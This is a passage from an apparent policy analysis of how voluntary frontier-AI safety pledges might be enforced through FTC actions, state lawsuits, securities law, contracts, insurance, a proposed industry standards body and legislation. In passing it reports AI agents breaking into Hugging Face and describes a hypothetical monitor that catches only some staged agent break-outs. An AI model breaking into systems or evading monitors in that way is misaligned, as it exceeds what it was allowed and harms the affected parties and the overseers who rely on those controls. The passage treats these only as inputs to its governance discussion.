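4. The order. Twitter settled without paying a fine. The final order, from 2011, barred it for 20 years from misleading users about security and privacy. Twitter also had to run a security programme and have an independent assessor check it every two years for ten years.
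5. The fine. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for breaking the order. Between 2013 and 2019 it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, but it can seek a fine when a company violates an order. This is why Twitter's fine came after an order, which the FTC had issued eleven years earlier.

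### Would the Accord's wording support a case?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord an innovative solution, partly because public promises could let the FTC punish companies that break them. The FTC's case against Twitter gives this argument some support, because it was built on a promise hardly more precise than "robust internal controls".

But the FTC could compare Twitter's security with ordinary good practice. Almost any security engineer in 2009 would have agreed that an administrator needs a strong password. Engineers have no similar agreement about how to monitor a thousand AI agents. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company whose monitor catches 40 of 100 staged break-outs, calls its controls "robust". It could probably find an expert to testify that catching 40 is good for this technology. Its lawyers could also argue that "robust" is puffery, vague praise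 that courts don't expect a reasonable buyer to rely on.

The Accord's promises, with the deadlines that the companies accepted in December, would therefore fare quite differently in court:

| Promise | What could make it deceptive | Likely strength of a case |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026 | The company says it has an auditor but doesn't | Strong |
| Controls against models entering systems "in unintended ways" | The company knew the controls didn't work | Moderate, with internal documents as evidence |
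| "Robust internal controls" | The company had almost no controls | Weak, except in gross cases |
| An aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 | The company never intended to try | Very weak |

A company could also argue that a pledge it signed at the White House isn't a claim to consumers, though that would be harder to argue if it repeated the pledge on a sales page. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to buyers. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not care whether the developer has a board committee, but a bank that gives the developer's agents access to its accounts probably does.

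The FTC can avoid some of these problems by calling a practice "unfair", which doesn't require a broken promise. It has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Its order must still be clearly worded. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonably designed" security programme, because it found the order too vague to enforce. A court might object to an order for "robust" AI controls for the same reason.

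The Cato Institute also has doubts, because the signatories don't say who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit, or which penalties the government may use. It worries that officials could punish companies with little justification, and cites the government's treatment of Anthropic. A clear criterion would help here too, because it would limit what officials can punish as well as what companies can do without penalty.

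The Cato Institute suggests that courts might, over time, come to treat the Accord as an industry standard, which could affect even developers that never signed it. Courts have also demanded more than standard industry practice. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for lacking an outside auditor, but only after someone had suffered harm and could link it to the missing audit.

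### The FTC investigation and the states' lawsuits

On 30 September, the day after the Accord's signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The timing was partly coincidental, because the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC would look at unfair and deceptive practices. President Trump and people close to his administration have cited agencies like the FTC as a reason new AI rules aren't needed.

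In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs evidence of what a company claimed as well as how it fell short. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

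By early December the FTC did not appear to have accused any of the companies of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should answer for harm their products cause, and compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it. That view would make it harder for a company to blame its agents. But Ferguson also attended the Accord's signing and helps lead Trump's task force on AI, so he may have to decide whether to sue companies over a pledge that his task force is helping to carry out.

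Eight states have moved faster, suing OpenAI on 14 October under their own laws to seek tougher safeguards (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). Arkansas accuses the company of telling users that ChatGPT was safe while knowing of serious risks, such as encouraging self-harm (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different ages.

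The Arkansas suit is about what OpenAI told users, not about the Accord, but it could still affect frontier development. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. To grant this, a judge would have to decide what counts as a working safeguard, which standards committees have been avoiding.

Arkansas also wants $10,000 per violation. OpenAI would owe $10,000 if a false claim counts as one violation, or $1 billion if it counts as a separate violation for each of 100,000 users who read it.

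### Investors, customers and insurers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* calls it the biggest initial offering in history. A company that makes a materially false statement in its offering documents can be liable to investors even if it didn't intend to deceive them. This gives a listed AI company a strong reason to be careful about what it says, but also a reason to say less or to attach warnings to each claim. Curi reports that Anthropic told investors the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

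Regulators can use investor law to act against misleading safety claims. After the first crash of a 737 MAX, Boeing assured the public that the aeroplane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said Boeing already knew that its flight-control software posed a safety problem and had begun to redesign it. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the charge, without admitting or denying it. The SEC didn't need a technical standard for safe software, because it could compare Boeing's public statements with what the company knew. But the charge was about misleading investors, and the settlement came almost four years after the crash.

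A customer can write into a contract the numbers that a public pledge leaves out. For example, a bank could require Larkspur's monitor to catch 90 of 100 staged break-outs from a named list, have a named laboratory repeat the test every quarter, and reserve the right to end the contract if the monitor fails. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties. A bank can negotiate such terms more easily than a dentist who buys the same product online, and people who aren't customers usually can't enforce them.

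A company that misrepresents its compliance with a federal contract can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue for the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's suit alleging that it had misrepresented its compliance with the cybersecurity rules in its federal contracts. The contracts specified the rules, so a court could have checked whether the company had followed them.

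OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes barring federal agencies from running frontier systems on government devices unless those systems have had a "recognized" safety evaluation. Someone would first have to decide which evaluations count, and how much a developer may change a model before it needs another evaluation.

Insurers can also make safeguards a condition of cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy. The manufacturer had said it required a second proof of identity at login, but according to Travelers it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. As with the contract, this worked because both sides knew what the safeguard was.

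An AI insurance policy would also have to define an event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two, with each occurrence covered for about $3.5 billion. Juries decided differently for different insurers because the policy wordings differed. The break-in at Hugging Face would invite the same dispute, because it could be counted as one event or about 700.

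Insurance is less promising for catastrophes. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $50 million has little reason to care whether an accident would cost $100 million or $100 billion.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set AI standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). As of early December, neither the companies nor any established news outlet seems to have announced a launch, although some websites describe the body as if it already existed.

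The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, the body that American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves. The comparison flatters the plan, at least as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes it:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 firms | Three companies behind the plan |
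| Subject of its rules | How firms sell, keep records and supervise staff | Tests before release, incident reports, certification of outside auditors |
| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Not reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | The SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties | None |
| Cost of leaving | The firm generally can't deal with the public | Nothing automatic |

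The last row probably matters most. FINRA fined the share-trading company Robinhood $57 million in 2021, and Robinhood couldn't simply resign, because federal law requires most brokers to belong. If the Standards Authority tried to fine OpenAI, OpenAI could leave. Its reputation would suffer somewhat, but it could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or a law required membership.

The SEC's role also protects FINRA's members, who can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage under a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A small developer that lost its certification from a body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no equivalent place to appeal unless the founders created one.

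The three companies deserve some credit for first seeking a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan. An unsupervised body could still do useful work, since common test methods and incident forms don't require a power to punish. The American nuclear industry's own inspectorate worked through peer pressure, although a regulator backed it. To discipline its members, the Authority would need written definitions of a breach, a procedure for deciding when one has happened, and a penalty worse than leaving.

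### When a company's own document becomes law

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If Larkspur writes in its framework that an outside firm will test its monitor every year, and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same promise in a blog post would not create that duty. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

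A signatory could make much of the Accord enforceable by copying it into its California framework, but it has little legal reason to do so, because each added promise gives it another way to break the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which probably leaves some of the policy's promises outside the statute. Companies can also revise their frameworks, although California requires them to publish material changes with a justification.

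*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will add mandatory audits in 2028.

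The European Union ties its voluntary code of practice to legal duties. The AI Act imposes these duties on every developer of a model with systemic risk, and the code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet them. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that ignores it has to show the European Commission in some other way that it meets its duties. Meta, which refused to sign, has to do the same.

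Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion, far more than California's $1 million. The Commission must take account of a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. It can therefore put real pressure on a company whose risk tiers look too generous, even though the code contains no figure to compare them with. To win a court case over such a tier, the Commission would still have to explain what a reasonable tier would be.

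### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills in Congress

OpenAI's June blueprint would turn much of this into federal law. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect their models' weights and undergo a yearly independent audit. The federal testing centre, then called CAISI, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Once this framework was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

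*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, offers the most detailed criticism, examining OpenAI's text provision by provision. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term. Khan compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

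Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state law too early, letting companies escape California's working rules before the federal ones could function. Congress could pass the override in a day, but developing testing methods and a supply of qualified assessors would take years. OpenAI writes that the override should come with the "comprehensive federal framework in place", so the disagreement is partly about what "in place" means. A law could settle this by keeping state duties in force until the federal testing centre had published its methods and evaluated, say, five models.

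Khan is also right that testing depends heavily on the tester's staff and speed when the tester can't block a release. Still, OpenAI's proposal would require developers to publish the findings and their response, so a company that released a model against the testers' advice would have to do so openly. Eight days after that proposal, Anthropic asked for a system like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

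Congress has not yet passed any of this into law. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports, pre-release tests and powers to suspend dangerous systems, and notes that none had become law.

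The chances of legislation seem to have improved since the midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won sweeping victories. The Business Times reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. That waiting period is unusually easy to check, as long as the law defines "latest model" and "train".

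Legislators elsewhere face the same drafting problem. Australia announced on 10 November that it would make its AI standards compulsory for frontier developers, with "significant penalties" and a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet set thresholds for which companies or models the law would cover. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

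### Competition law and smaller companies

Rivals may agree on rules to protect the public or themselves. Crowell & Moring warns that the Accord signatories' regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

In 1980, an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in its model electrical code, which many local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel-pipe maker was not immune from antitrust liability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could be similarly tempted to choose a test that their own models pass and a cheaper rival's model fails.

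Antitrust law can also block useful cooperation, as it did in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. OpenAI wants Congress to give developers legal certainty when they share information about threats, tests and incidents. The request is reasonable for test methods, because a common way to count break-outs doesn't limit what anyone sells. An agreement to release models more slowly is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, even if the motive is good. Congress could allow such agreements in narrow cases, supervised by a government agency. Public supervision helps here too, as courts have given rule-making like FINRA's considerable protection from antitrust suits because the SEC oversees it.

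Even a fair standard can favour large companies. A $1 million audit takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million, but 5% for one with sales of $20 million. California and Illinois largely avoid this by exempting smaller developers from the heavier duties. Khan warns that OpenAI's audits and tests could still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier.

An exemption for small companies can't extend to every risk, because a small company can train a dangerous model or release one with open weights. A public fund that paid for a start-up's first evaluation would protect competition better than letting the start-up skip it. The Cato Institute points out that smaller companies had no say in the Accord but may end up bound by it, and money won't solve that problem.

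### Does self-regulation delay laws or prepare them?

Critics suspect that voluntary pledges serve mainly to prevent legislation. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 meant them as a stopgap, but more than three years later Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The Accord's signatories say only that it may make sense to turn their promises into law "over time". According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

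The pledges may not have caused the delay. Congress is slow on many subjects on which companies have made no pledges, and the Trump administration opposed new AI rules for its own reasons. Several signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also asked for legislation, though a company can support a law in general and still resist each actual bill.

There is better evidence that voluntary practice can shape a law. Several developers published safety frameworks before any statute required them, and SB 53 then made publication compulsory for large developers. OpenAI now cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a federal one. FINRA's predecessor also grew out of a voluntary association of investment bankers. Congress gave such associations a legal basis in 1938 and let members deny trade discounts to firms that didn't join. It didn't make membership compulsory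 for nearly all brokers until 1983.

The brokers' example is an encouraging sign of where self-regulation can lead, though getting there takes a long time. It also suggests that a voluntary scheme can give legislators tested rules, records of who broke them, and an organisation that knows how to inspect. The Accord has produced none of these yet. If its auditors publish their criteria and findings in 2027, Congress would have something to copy, but neither the Accord nor the December terms require the auditors to publish.
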